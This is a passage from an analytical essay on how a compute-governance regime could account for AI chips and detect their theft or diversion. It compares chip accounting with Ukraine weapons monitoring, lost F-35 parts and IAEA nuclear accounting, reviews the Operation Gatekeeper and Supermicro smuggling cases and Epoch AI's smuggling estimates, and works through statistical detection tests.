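The records improved quickly once Ukraine began sending quarterly lists by serial number. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the share of items that were overdue fell from 60 per cent in June 2023 to 12 per cent in May 2024, while the value of the weapons on the list grew to $2.61 billion. When officials compared the new lists with the database, they found weapons in Ukraine that were not in the database, and 421 items that Ukrainian staff had earlier listed as lost, destroyed or expended but now listed as on hand.

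Those 421 items suggest that staff could record a chip as "lost" or "destroyed" while it is still on a shelf, even without intending to deceive anyone. A chip count should therefore compare the serial numbers found on site with both the current register and the list of chips recorded as gone. If a "destroyed" chip responds to a challenge, that needs an explanation, because its owner could be using it without accounting for it.

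### Errors at handovers

Weapons that other countries passed on to Ukraine had the worst records. In a sample of 175 of these weapons, DoD OIG found no inventory data for 52, or 30 per cent. Officials had entered data for another 50 only after Ukrainian staff had counted them or the transfer papers had turned up. In a separate sample of 141 weapons that came directly from the United States, officials had entered data for 137 within 45 days, including 100 within a week.

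The difference probably comes from the number of offices involved. The State Department approved these transfers but did not always tell the military officials who kept the lists for the two countries. A weapon in Ukraine could therefore still be on the donor's list. An American official in one donor country believed the opposite had also happened, and that some Stinger missiles and grips on Ukraine's list had never left, although Washington had approved the transfer. A chip may similarly pass from the manufacturer to a server builder, a cloud company and a customer, and a compute regime should not treat approval of a sale as the recipient's confirmation of delivery.

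The percentages should not be applied to data centers. A senior Pentagon official reasonably objected to the first evaluation, saying that nobody could keep perfectly accurate, up-to-date records in a war. Officials could not safely check missiles at the front, while a data-center operator can check most of his chips in minutes. But the handover problem did not depend on the fighting, because much of it arose between offices far from the front.

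GAO found a similar problem with spare parts for the F-35 fighter. The US government owns a shared pool of these parts, which two main contractors manage at more than 50 sites. According to GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023), one contractor recorded over a million parts, worth more than $85 million, as lost, damaged or destroyed between May 2018 and October 2022.

The million lost parts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many parts the pool contains. The F-35 program office spent about $12 million on an inventory and still could not say how many parts there were or where they were. Operators will presumably watch a $31,000 chip more closely than the lost parts, which were worth about $85 on average because the pool includes bolts and screws. But a high price does not guarantee good records. The losses included 34 actuator doors, worth about $94,000 each, that disappeared in late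 2019. The contractor had still not reported them to the program office when GAO examined its data.

The reason was a disagreement about whose books the parts belonged on. One contractor treated them as government property under its contract and reported every loss through the official system. The other argued that the parts had left the contract once the government accepted them, and kept its losses in its own spreadsheets. It reported about 60,000 of the million to the program office, which reviewed less than 2 per cent of the total. Chips could be left out of official records in the same way when one company owns them, another runs the building and a third rents the computing power. The regime has to name one of the three as responsible for each chip's records.

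### What a correction should require

In the IAEA glossary, a correction to nuclear accounts fixes an identified mistake or brings in a better measurement. An adjustment records a difference that remains, such as material unaccounted for (MUF). A chip regime should make the same distinction. If an operator cannot identify the mistake, they cannot enter a correction, and the chip stays on the unreconciled list.

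For a suspected typing error, staff would first look for a missing chip whose serial number resembles that of an unlisted one. A resemblance is weak evidence, because 150 missing and 65 unlisted chips make 9,750 possible pairs, and if the manufacturer numbers chips in sequence, the numbers of two chips from the same delivery may differ by one digit. An operator who had sold the missing chip and secretly bought the unlisted one could claim the difference was a typing error.

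The manufacturer's records can usually settle the matter. If the manufacturer never issued the missing number, no such chip exists and the entry must be a mistake. If it did issue the number, the chip exists and the operator has to show where it is. The manufacturer should also be able to confirm that it sold the unlisted chip to this operator or its supplier.

Other corrections need a dated document from the time of the event, preferably one that another company also holds. The glossary's example of a source document is a delivery receipt signed by the shipper and the receiver. American officials needed similar papers to complete the record of a weapon that was found in Ukraine, because the database had to show where it came from and under what authority. The serial-number lists lacked this information, so the military began a project to digitise the transfer papers signed in Poland.

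Inspectors can check a document against the site's operating records, as they do at nuclear plants. A reactor's operating records show where each fuel element is at any time. A data center's job logs and monitoring data could serve the same purpose. If an operator produces a receipt showing that a chip left in November, but the logs show it running a job in December, either the receipt or the logs are wrong.

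A correction has to leave the old entry visible. At a nuclear plant, each correction must identify the entry it changes, and the accounting records must include all corrections. An inspector can then reconstruct the book as it stood on the day of the count. A chip ledger should also record who made each change, when, and why.

Inspectors could use such a log to track the rate of corrections. The 65 typing errors and unrecorded replacements in the example come to 0.065 per cent of the register, few enough for an inspector to check every one. If the same operator made 400 corrections the next year, the inspector would want to know whether they had a single cause, such as an overlooked email, or 400 separate ones. Corrections that remove a missing chip without explaining an unlisted one deserve the most attention, because a thief would need that kind to hide a theft. A high rate should lead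 to questions rather than an automatic fine, which would give operators a reason to leave their mistakes uncorrected.

### Why corrections need a deadline

Suppose an operator has secretly sold 1,000 of his 100,000 chips and reports all of them as present. An inspector who checks a random sample of 299 will find about three missing. If the operator is still allowed to correct the register, he can produce three forged receipts and say that a clerk forgot to enter the shipments. Explaining those three chips would remove the sample's evidence of the larger loss.

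The inspector should therefore draw the sample after the operator has finished both his count and his corrections. The operator may still explain an absence that the sample reveals, but the inspector should keep it as a finding and read more chips. If 997 other chips are missing, a second sample of 299 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

There should be a time limit for explaining chips that the operator itself reported missing, too. Thirty days might be enough for a manufacturer to look up a serial number, but tracing a chip through two or three companies could take longer. After the deadline, the regime would close the year's accounts with whatever remained unreconciled. An operator who found a receipt six months later could still submit it, and the ledger would record the explanation in the current period with a reference to the old entry. The closed year's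 figure would stay the same, because otherwise an operator could keep reducing it for years and officials could not compare one year's result with another's.

The glossary's definition of a correction sets no deadline, but nuclear accounting makes backdated entries harder in another way. The IAEA matches reported shipments with reported receipts, and twice a year it sends states the results and asks for any further information it needs. An operator who invented a shipment would need somebody else to invent the receipt. The same check would work for chips sold to an independent company. But if one company owns both sites, it can write both entries itself, so the inspector should ask for a signed response from the chip at its new address.

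## Theft and diversion

If a chip is still missing after the operator has corrected the register and heard from the repairers, it may have been stolen or diverted. A thief takes chips without the owner's consent. The owner loses about $31,000 per chip and will usually want to tell the police and the insurer. In a diversion, the owner sends the chips somewhere they are not allowed to go, and so has a reason to hide it. Nuclear practice treats the two separately. States guard their plants against thieves, while the IAEA checks that states are not diverting material.

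### What each does to the accounts

| What happened | What the register shows | What a count finds |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves took chips and the owner noticed | "Lost", with a dated report | No gap |
| Thieves took chips and nobody noticed | Chips still present | Missing chips |
| An employee took chips and edited the register | A false repair or write-off | No gap |
| The owner sold chips and left the register alone | Chips still present | Missing chips, if somebody independent checks |
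| The owner sold chips and altered the register | A false failure, shipment or correction | No gap |

A theft that the owner reports promptly causes the least trouble, because the records then show why the chips are gone. But a police report may contain little more than the owner's statement, so a "lost" entry should also have evidence from others, such as the carrier or the insurer. The regime should send the serial numbers to manufacturers and repairers, who may be the first to see a stolen chip again. As with corrections, an automatic fine would discourage honest reports.

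The smuggling estimates below include only chips that reached China. They are not theft rates, because they would exclude a chip stolen and resold within the same country.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 American prosecutors unsealed several cases from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu had pleaded guilty, in what the local US attorney called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. The court set his sentencing for February 2026. Hsu bought H100s and H200s through his company, Hao Global, which the US attorney described as a shell with almost no assets. More than $50 million for the purchases came from companies and people with ties to China.

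The $160 million in the headline is more than the value of the chips that got through. The US attorney said the authorities had kept about $100 million worth from going overseas, which leaves about $60 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites the plea agreement's figure of 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At $31,000 each, they would be worth about $55 million.

A stocktaking did not uncover the scheme. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a Commerce Department agent, describes how investigators interviewed a logistics company's representative in May 2025 and learned of 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, with 26 more on the way. An undercover agent visited the warehouse two days later, and the authorities detained about $30 million of equipment. They also searched export filings for similar consignments.

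The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One had a lawyer send a demand letter, then offered to call off the lawyer and pay $1 million for the chips. If owners with something to hide would rather buy back stolen chips than report the theft, theft reports will undercount thefts of diverted chips.

Before paying, the buyers sent six people to open every box and check its contents against a list, in effect a physical inventory. The list had 91 H200 baseboards (which hold eight chips each), 43 A100 modules, 14 cards, and 31 servers and motherboards. The agents' list also had 91 H200 baseboards, and its other entries add up to 43, 14 and 31 under different descriptions. The 14 cards on the first list seem to correspond to 14 boxes of ten H200s on the agents' list, so two careful counts of the same warehouse could agree on the number of items and still differ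 by 126 chips.

Fox swore the affidavit to support a charge against Benlin Yuan, president of a Virginia IT company, whom Fox accuses of organising the buyers' inspection. Its claims are allegations and had to establish only probable cause. Hsu's guilty plea does not prove the accusations against Yuan.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw (Supermicro's co-founder), Ruei-Tsang Chang (a manager in its Taiwan office) and Ting-Wei Sun (a broker). According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of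 these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Sun is the only defendant who has pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he did so in October 2026, to four counts that included conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that his sentencing is due in September 2027 and describes Chang as still a fugitive. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

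Supermicro is not a defendant. Its independent directors said in August that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though Gerut writes that the company gave few details. Singapore is also investigating. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which says it has been responsive.

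The early warnings in the Supermicro case came from purchasing rather than from a count of servers. According to the indictment summarised in NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers. A compute regime could routinely check for this mismatch by comparing each buyer's purchases with the floor space and electricity at its sites.

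Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected it in December. Prosecutors allege that inspectors saw substitutes for the real servers and that people involved in the scheme had removed identifying labels.

In an earlier review, in 2024, a Supermicro director had also found no signs of diversion in 11 export transactions. According to Gerut, court records indicate that the scheme was already under way by then. If one transaction in twenty had been a diversion, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57 per cent chance of missing them all. Even if the sample had included diversions, the director might not have spotted them, because prosecutors say the defendants falsified the paperwork.

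### Estimates of the total

Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. It thinks these figures are almost certainly undercounts.

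Chips can also be detected after they arrive. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that in October the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring data left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that the chips could be elsewhere, with their traffic passing through China, and that it had not established any violation. But the data included each chip's unique identifier, so with a global register an official could have looked up who was supposed to have them.

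Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. It excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet, which is generally legal.

The estimate combines two calculations, including one of chips diverted from legitimate sales channels. For these, Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89 per cent of the total. Megaspeed imported more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reports that Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer, so the two figures probably do not overlap.

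Epoch AI first discounts the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted, and for Megaspeed its range starts at zero. It then adjusts for undiscovered cases by assuming that journalists and the authorities have detected about a quarter of all diversion. The resulting median is 530,000.

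A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the calculation in effect counts less than half of the alleged total. The detection rate matters even more. With the same 130,000 detected chips, a rate of 10 per cent would imply 1.3 million smuggled, and a rate of 80 per cent about 165,000. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible in its main text, although a note gives the upper end as 60 per cent. It has no direct evidence for chips, so it draws on detection rates for tax evasion (which it puts at 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes his earlier shipments. This argument seems reasonable but does little to narrow the range of plausible rates.

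The other calculation starts from the black market in China, where reselling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by what each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, based on newspaper investigations that found roughly 70 to 100. It assumes each sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States had also restricted the weaker H20. It then adds chips that buyers import without going through these sellers, assuming that the sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

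Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. This produces a narrower interval than either calculation alone. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because both calculations rely on several of the same cases, and a reporting error could bias both in the same direction.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same year is 169,000. The gap is wider in computing power, with 103,000 H100-equivalents for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s.

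The two estimates are close but not independent. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and its usual range of sales per seller from the CNAS model. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents and also started from the CNAS figure. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical seller, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### What Nvidia's half of one per cent is a share of

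Nvidia gives a far smaller figure. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor". It is unclear from The Vanguard USA's account of the statement what total that percentage refers to.

The diverted servers could be measured against the world's stock of AI chips. If 660,000 is 3 per cent of that stock, the total is about 22 million H100-equivalents, and half of one per cent is 110,000. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China would be roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.13 per cent. All $2.5 billion would be 0.64 per cent, slightly over Nvidia's limit.

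Nvidia may also have meant a share of its sales. For the claim to be true, its sales would then have to exceed $102 billion if it counted the $510 million, or $500 billion if it counted the full $2.5 billion.

The spokesperson compared the diverted chips to the "ocean of domestic compute China already has", but the claim of less than half of one per cent is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures if that means a share of China's computing power. Those figures put China's stock at about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and half of one per cent of that is 10,000. For 29,000 to be less than half of one per cent, the stock would have had to roughly triple by October 2026.

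The numerators differ as well. Nvidia counted the diversion that had come up in court, while Epoch AI tried to estimate all diversion, including undetected cases. If Nvidia's denominator was the world stock and court cases covered a quarter of all diversion, its half of one per cent would become 2 per cent, not far from Epoch AI's 3. Nvidia's figure may well be accurate, but it does not show that smuggling is negligible.

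Nvidia has also been wrong about this before. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He added that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tons, according to a letter from two senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That same month, federal agents detained the chips in the New Jersey warehouse. Weight is also not much of an obstacle to smuggling. GZERO Media says forklifts and shipping containers were allegedly used to smuggle 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, from Taiwan to China.

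### Balanced books without the chips

Suppose a chip register had covered the Supermicro sales, which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips. Supermicro would have recorded the chips as shipped, and Company-1 would have confirmed receiving all of them by serial number, so the shipper-receiver difference would have been zero. Company-1 could then have listed the chips as spares in a warehouse and reported that its staff had found every one. The register would have shown no missing chips, even if most of them were in China.

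A closed ledger therefore shows that the entries agree with one another, not that the chips are present. Here, the same people allegedly influenced the entries on both sides of the sale. Matching the two companies' records works well against clerical errors and thieves with access to only one set of books, but it offers little protection when seller and buyer cooperate.

A few independent readings would have been much stronger evidence. If half of the 80,000 chips were missing, an inspector who picked five at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. But to get signed responses, he would have had to insist that staff unpack the servers and switch them on. Inspectors should probably start with large stocks of idle chips, even when the paperwork is perfect, because few honest companies would leave $2.5 billion of new hardware in boxes for months.

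## Testing whether the unreconciled remainder is innocent

After the repairers had replied and the clerks had corrected the register, the operator in the worked example still could not account for 25 of its 100,000 chips. A nuclear inspector would compare such a gap with sigma MUF, the spread that measurement error alone would produce. Counting chips involves almost no measurement error, so a chip inspector instead needs to know how many chips honest operators usually fail to account for.

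There seem to be no published figures on how many AI chips an honest operator fails to reconcile. The calculations below assume that an honest operator with 100,000 chips ends an average year with 20 unreconciled ones, or one in 5,000. This baseline is invented, and the results depend heavily on it.

### The Poisson test

An honest operator with an average of 20 will have more in some years and fewer in others. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each total when many objects each have a small, independent chance of going astray, like letters in the post. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k losses is

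P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The standard deviation is the square root of the average, about 4.5 chips here. It serves the same purpose as sigma MUF, but is calculated from the baseline alone.

Adding up these probabilities shows that an honest operator would have 28 or more unreconciled chips in 5.2 per cent of years and 29 or more in 3.4 per cent. To keep the false alarm probability below 5 per cent, the alarm has to go off at 29 chips, so the 25 in the example do not trigger it.

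Suppose an operator diverts 10 chips and leaves them on the book. The alarm then goes off if at least 19 other chips are unreconciled for innocent reasons, which happens 62 per cent of the time.

| Chips diverted | Innocent chips needed for an alarm | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 21% |
| 10 | 19 | 62% |
| 16 | 13 | 96% |
| 17 | 12 | 98% |

If the baseline is right, the test can detect the loss of 17 H100s, the smallest number that exceeds the draft treaty's threshold. Accounting at the large reprocessing plant described earlier could reliably detect only a loss of 33 significant quantities or more. The smallest loss the test can detect grows more slowly than the fleet. With a million chips and an average of 200 unreconciled, the test would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of about 50 chips.

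Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty, however. An operator who has diverted 10 chips is about as likely as an honest one to end the year with exactly 25 unreconciled. The honest operator's chance is 4.5 per cent, and the diverter's is 5.2 per cent because he needs exactly 15 other chips to go unreconciled innocently.

Unlisted chips need a separate test with their own baseline.

### When chips go missing together

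The Poisson distribution assumes that one missing chip does not make another more likely. In practice, a carrier may lose a whole pallet, or a failed database migration may scramble the location records of several hundred chips at once. The total then varies more from year to year than a Poisson distribution with the same average would predict.

If chips always went missing in pairs, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would double from 20 to 40. The table shows the effect of a doubled variance under the negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

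| | Variance 20 | Variance 40, same alarm | Variance 40, higher alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm level | 29 | 29 | 33 |
| False alarm probability | 3.4% | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| Chance of detecting 10 diverted chips | 62% | 56% | 32% |
| Chance of detecting 16 diverted chips | 96% | 89% | 69% |

If officials leave the alarm threshold at 29, they will wrongly suspect nearly three times as many honest operators. If they raise it to 33 to prevent this, the test will have a 95 per cent chance of catching a thief only if he takes at least 22 chips.

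Losses in large batches weaken the test far more. Suppose an operator loses 14 chips a year one at a time, and a pallet of 60 about once every ten years. The average is still 20 chips a year, but the variance is 374. An alarm set at 29 would go off in about one year in ten, almost always because of a pallet. To bring the false alarm probability back to about 3.5 per cent, officials would have to raise the threshold to 76. In a year without a lost pallet, the operator could then divert 50 chips with less than a 1 per cent chance of setting off the alarm.

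Serial numbers offer a better solution. If the register shows that 60 missing chips were all in one shipment, the inspector can treat their loss as a single incident and test the other missing chips against a baseline of 14. He must still investigate the incident, because a thief can take a whole pallet. He can treat a database failure the same way, although an old copy of the register would probably account for most of those chips before the accounts closed.

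Officials need a clear explanation to leave the bad years out when calculating the baseline. The IAEA warns in its glossary that discarding unusual values without one can make the data look less variable than they are. An operator who has shown that a carrier lost a pallet of chips can justify leaving those chips out of the single-loss baseline, but officials have no such justification when nobody knows what happened to the chips.

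### Where the baseline comes from

Operators will also differ in how well they keep records. Suppose half average 10 unreconciled chips a year and the other half 30. The overall average is 20, so officials set the alarm at 29 for everyone. A careless but honest operator would then set it off in 60 per cent of years, while a careful operator who diverted 10 chips would set it off in less than 1 per cent.

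Officials could set each operator's baseline from its own history, but a dishonest operator could inflate that baseline, just as he could inflate the expected failure rate. If he diverts 10 chips every year from the start, his accounts will show an average of 30 unreconciled chips a year. With that average, an alarm set at 41 would have a false alarm probability of about 3 per cent. His diversion of 10 chips would trigger it in about 1 per cent of years, compared with 62 per cent if the alarm were set from the true baseline. The test would detect only an increase in the number he diverts.

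One operator's history is also too short to be a reliable baseline. If last year's total of 20 were the only evidence, this year's total would have to reach 33 for the increase to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Wheeler (2018) examined this kind of comparison using simulated pairs of counts in *Testing changes in short run crime patterns*, and pointed out that no test will reliably detect tiny differences between them.

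Baselines for groups of similar operators would reduce both problems. If one of 50 operators diverts 10 chips a year, the group's average rises only from 20 to 20.2. One year of accounts from each of 20 sites of this size would contain about 400 unreconciled chips, enough to estimate the average to within about 5 per cent. But if diversion is common in the group, the baseline will include it.

The nuclear equivalent is better protected against this. The IAEA estimates measurement error from past data for each facility, type of material and measurement method, often by comparing the operator's figures with its own inspectors' measurements. Chip officials could similarly base their estimates on sites where inspectors had joined the count and the search. Even then, they could not be sure that the chips nobody found were innocent losses. Chips that later turn up in a storeroom would provide some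 evidence, but only about losses that are eventually explained.

Random recalls would be less useful for estimating the baseline. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the US Commerce Department pick chips by serial number from a central registry and require their owners to send them to an official facility at short notice. This would be a strong test of whether an exporter's customer still had a large stock. But if 20 of 100,000 chips are missing, a recall of 1,000 random chips would include an average of only 0.2 missing chips. Officials would have to recall a large part of the fleet to measure a rate that low.

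### Diversion spread over several years

A thief who takes five chips a year from the operator in the example has about a 21 per cent chance of setting off the alarm in any one year. Over five years, the yearly test has a 70 per cent chance of detecting him at least once, but an honest operator has a 16 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If officials raise the yearly alarm threshold to 32, the five-year chance of a false alarm falls to 4 per cent, but the chance of detecting the thief falls to 33 per cent.

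Adding up the unreconciled chips over several years works better, as it does for cumulative MUF. An honest operator would expect 100 unreconciled chips in five years, with a standard deviation of 10. If officials test the total once, with an alarm at 119 chips, they have a 3.5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 74 per cent chance of detecting the 25 stolen chips.

A small, steady excess in random counts is easier to detect over a longer period. *Kes Sigma Data Challenge*, a study of radiation counts, calculates how strong a signal must be to stand out from a background of 28 counts a second. A one-second signal must be 108 per cent of the background, but a five-minute signal needs to be only 5.5 per cent.

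The cumulative test also limits how much an operator can steal by waiting to see how many innocent losses there are. The detection probabilities above assume that the thief takes his chips before he knows that number, so they overstate how well the yearly test works against an operator who controls the count. If he finds that 15 chips are unexplained, he can sell another 13, report 28 and be certain of passing. On average he could take about eight chips a year this way, worth about $250,000. But 28 unreconciled chips a year would come to 140 in five years, far above the cumulative alarm. To stay below it, he could take only about 18 chips over the five years instead of 40.

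Officials may not want to wait five years. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, based on Page's test, lets them check every year for a sustained rise. They choose a reference value slightly above the baseline, say 22, and each year add the difference between the operator's total and 22 to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, they reset it to zero. Totals of 25, 27, 24 and 26 would give running sums of 3, 8, 10 and 14, although none of the four totals would trigger the ordinary alarm.

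The alarm level for the running sum depends on how often officials will accept a false alarm. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* expresses this as the average number of periods between false alarms. An average of 100 periods corresponds to a false alarm probability of about 1 per cent in each period. With yearly accounts, an honest operator would face one false alarm a century on average.

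Other versions put more weight on recent years. *A comparison of CUSUM, EWMA, and temporal scan statistics* tested several methods on simulated Poisson counts. CUSUM did better when the increase was large and late, while the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) did better when it was small and early. The second case is closer to an operator who takes a few chips every year from the beginning. But the choice of method probably matters less than the baseline.

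An error in the baseline adds up over the years, as a biased scale's error does in cumulative MUF. If an honest operator averages 24 unreconciled chips a year and officials assume 20, the yearly test gives a false alarm 18 per cent of the time and the five-year test 55 per cent. Officials should therefore be more certain of the baseline before they rely on multi-year totals.

### Diversion spread over many sites

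A company with several data centers can also take a few chips from each. Suppose it has ten sites like the one in the example and takes four chips from each, 40 in all. If inspectors test each site separately and set the alarm at 33 unreconciled chips, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, they have a 29 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. If they instead add up the unreconciled chips at all ten sites, they should expect a total of 200 without diversion. Setting the alarm at 227 gives them an 83 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, with about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm.

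Pooling makes a theft at a single site harder to detect. If the company takes 16 chips from one site and none from the others, that site's own test has a 96 per cent chance of raising an alarm at 29, but the pooled test has only a 23 per cent chance. Inspectors need both tests, and must allow for the extra false alarms that more tests produce. Pooling also requires a clear rule for whose total each missing chip counts towards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip, which would settle most cases.

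Unrelated operators may also share a carrier or a repairer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a central registry would help officials notice patterns of diversion and inconsistencies between reports. Suppose a carrier handles a tenth of all chips but handled 8 of the 25 unreconciled ones. If the losses had nothing to do with the carrier, the chance of 8 or more would be about 0.2 per cent. But an official who checked ten such carriers would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one such result by coincidence, and also searching by repairer, chip model and warehouse would raise that chance. Such a pattern is a good reason to look at the carrier's records, but it does not prove that the carrier stole anything.

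The number of tests matters most when one authority oversees the whole industry. If 1,000 honest sites each have a 3.4 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 34 will set one off every year. If one more site has diverted 16 chips, its alarm will probably be among the 35 on the inspectors' desks, with nothing in the totals to show which it is. (A thousand sites as big as the one in the example would hold about five times as many advanced AI chips as exist, but smaller sites with the same false alarm probability would cause just as many false alarms.)

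Officials could reduce the false alarms to fewer than one a year by raising the alarm threshold for a site of 100,000 chips from 29 missing chips to 36. The chance of detecting a diversion of 16 chips would then fall from 96 to 53 per cent. The right threshold depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm the missing chips could do.

### The case against an allowance

Others would reject the test altogether, as the IAEA already does at facilities where inspectors count sealed items. A chip has a serial number, an owner and a last known location, so an investigator always has somewhere to start. On this view, if the allowance is 28 chips, operators know they can lose that many without having to answer questions.

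An inquiry can also reveal weaknesses that do not show up in the totals. In 2000 the operator of the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut found that two spent fuel rods were missing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to the operator that a 1980 revision of the storage pool map had accidentally removed the rods' location, and that the annual inventories had not identified the rods afterwards. A statistical test of the accounts would have passed Millstone every year for two decades, and it would also miss a chip whose entry in the register somebody had overwritten.

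GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005) reports that the search for the Millstone rods led the NRC to tell its inspectors to look for loose rods at other plants. At Vermont Yankee in 2004, they found that the yearly inventory had never included a check that two pieces of fuel rod were still in their container. The operator found the pieces three months later, elsewhere in the same pool.

These inquiries were expensive. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International put the cost of the Millstone investigation into two missing rods at $9 million. The operator never found them, but concluded that they had probably gone to a low-level waste site in South Carolina. The NRC agreed, but also fined the operator $288,000. Vermont Yankee's search and the review of its procedures cost several million dollars. Chips are much easier to search for than radioactive objects under 20 feet of water,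 so these figures are not a guide to the cost of an inquiry into a missing chip. But the Millstone case shows that an organisation can spend millions looking for two items and still have only a probable explanation.

The most expensive example involved two classified computer disks that had never existed. In July 2004 the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory reported them missing, and its director suspended all but critical work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that, according to investigators, staff had entered inventory numbers for disks that were never created, and the employees responsible then falsified records to cover up the mistake. The laboratory put the cost of the suspension at $121 million, and its parent agency gave an upper limit of $370 million, but GAO considered neither figure accurate. The missing disks were only part of the reason for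 the suspension. A laser had partially blinded a student a few weeks before, and the director was responding to a year of safety and security incidents.

Most of the expense at Los Alamos came from stopping work at a large laboratory. A regime could require an inquiry into every missing chip without shutting down a data center. If one chip in 5,000 went unreconciled each year, the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would produce about 4,000 cases a year. At two days per case, about 36 full-time investigators could handle them. That is a small expense for a global regime, so it is hard to argue that individual inquiries are unaffordable in general.

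The better argument for an allowance is that some inquiries will fail. By the time a chip counts as unreconciled, the operator has searched the building, asked the repairers and checked the manufacturer's records. Another two days of inquiry will explain some of the remaining chips but not all. Officials then have to use the Poisson test to decide whether more chips are left over than an honest operator would have. A rule that treated every unexplained chip as a violation would punish nearly every large operator. It would also tempt staff to invent explanations, as staff at Los Alamos did, and the easiest explanation to invent would often be a false write-off.

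Small losses may also matter less than the effort spent pursuing them suggests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data center capable of training the most advanced models needs a great many chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects that officials could reduce unaccounted-for computing power to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Below that level, a country that wanted a little more could buy gaming hardware instead. This argument is weaker if many operators each lose a few chips to the same buyer, since a thousand sites losing eight chips each per year would supply that buyer with 8,000 a year.

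Officials can keep track of the chips an allowance covers. If one of the 25 later answers a challenge from a data center in another country, the operator should have to explain it, even though his total for that year passed the test.

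## Investigating a discrepancy: Tokai, THORP and Megaspeed

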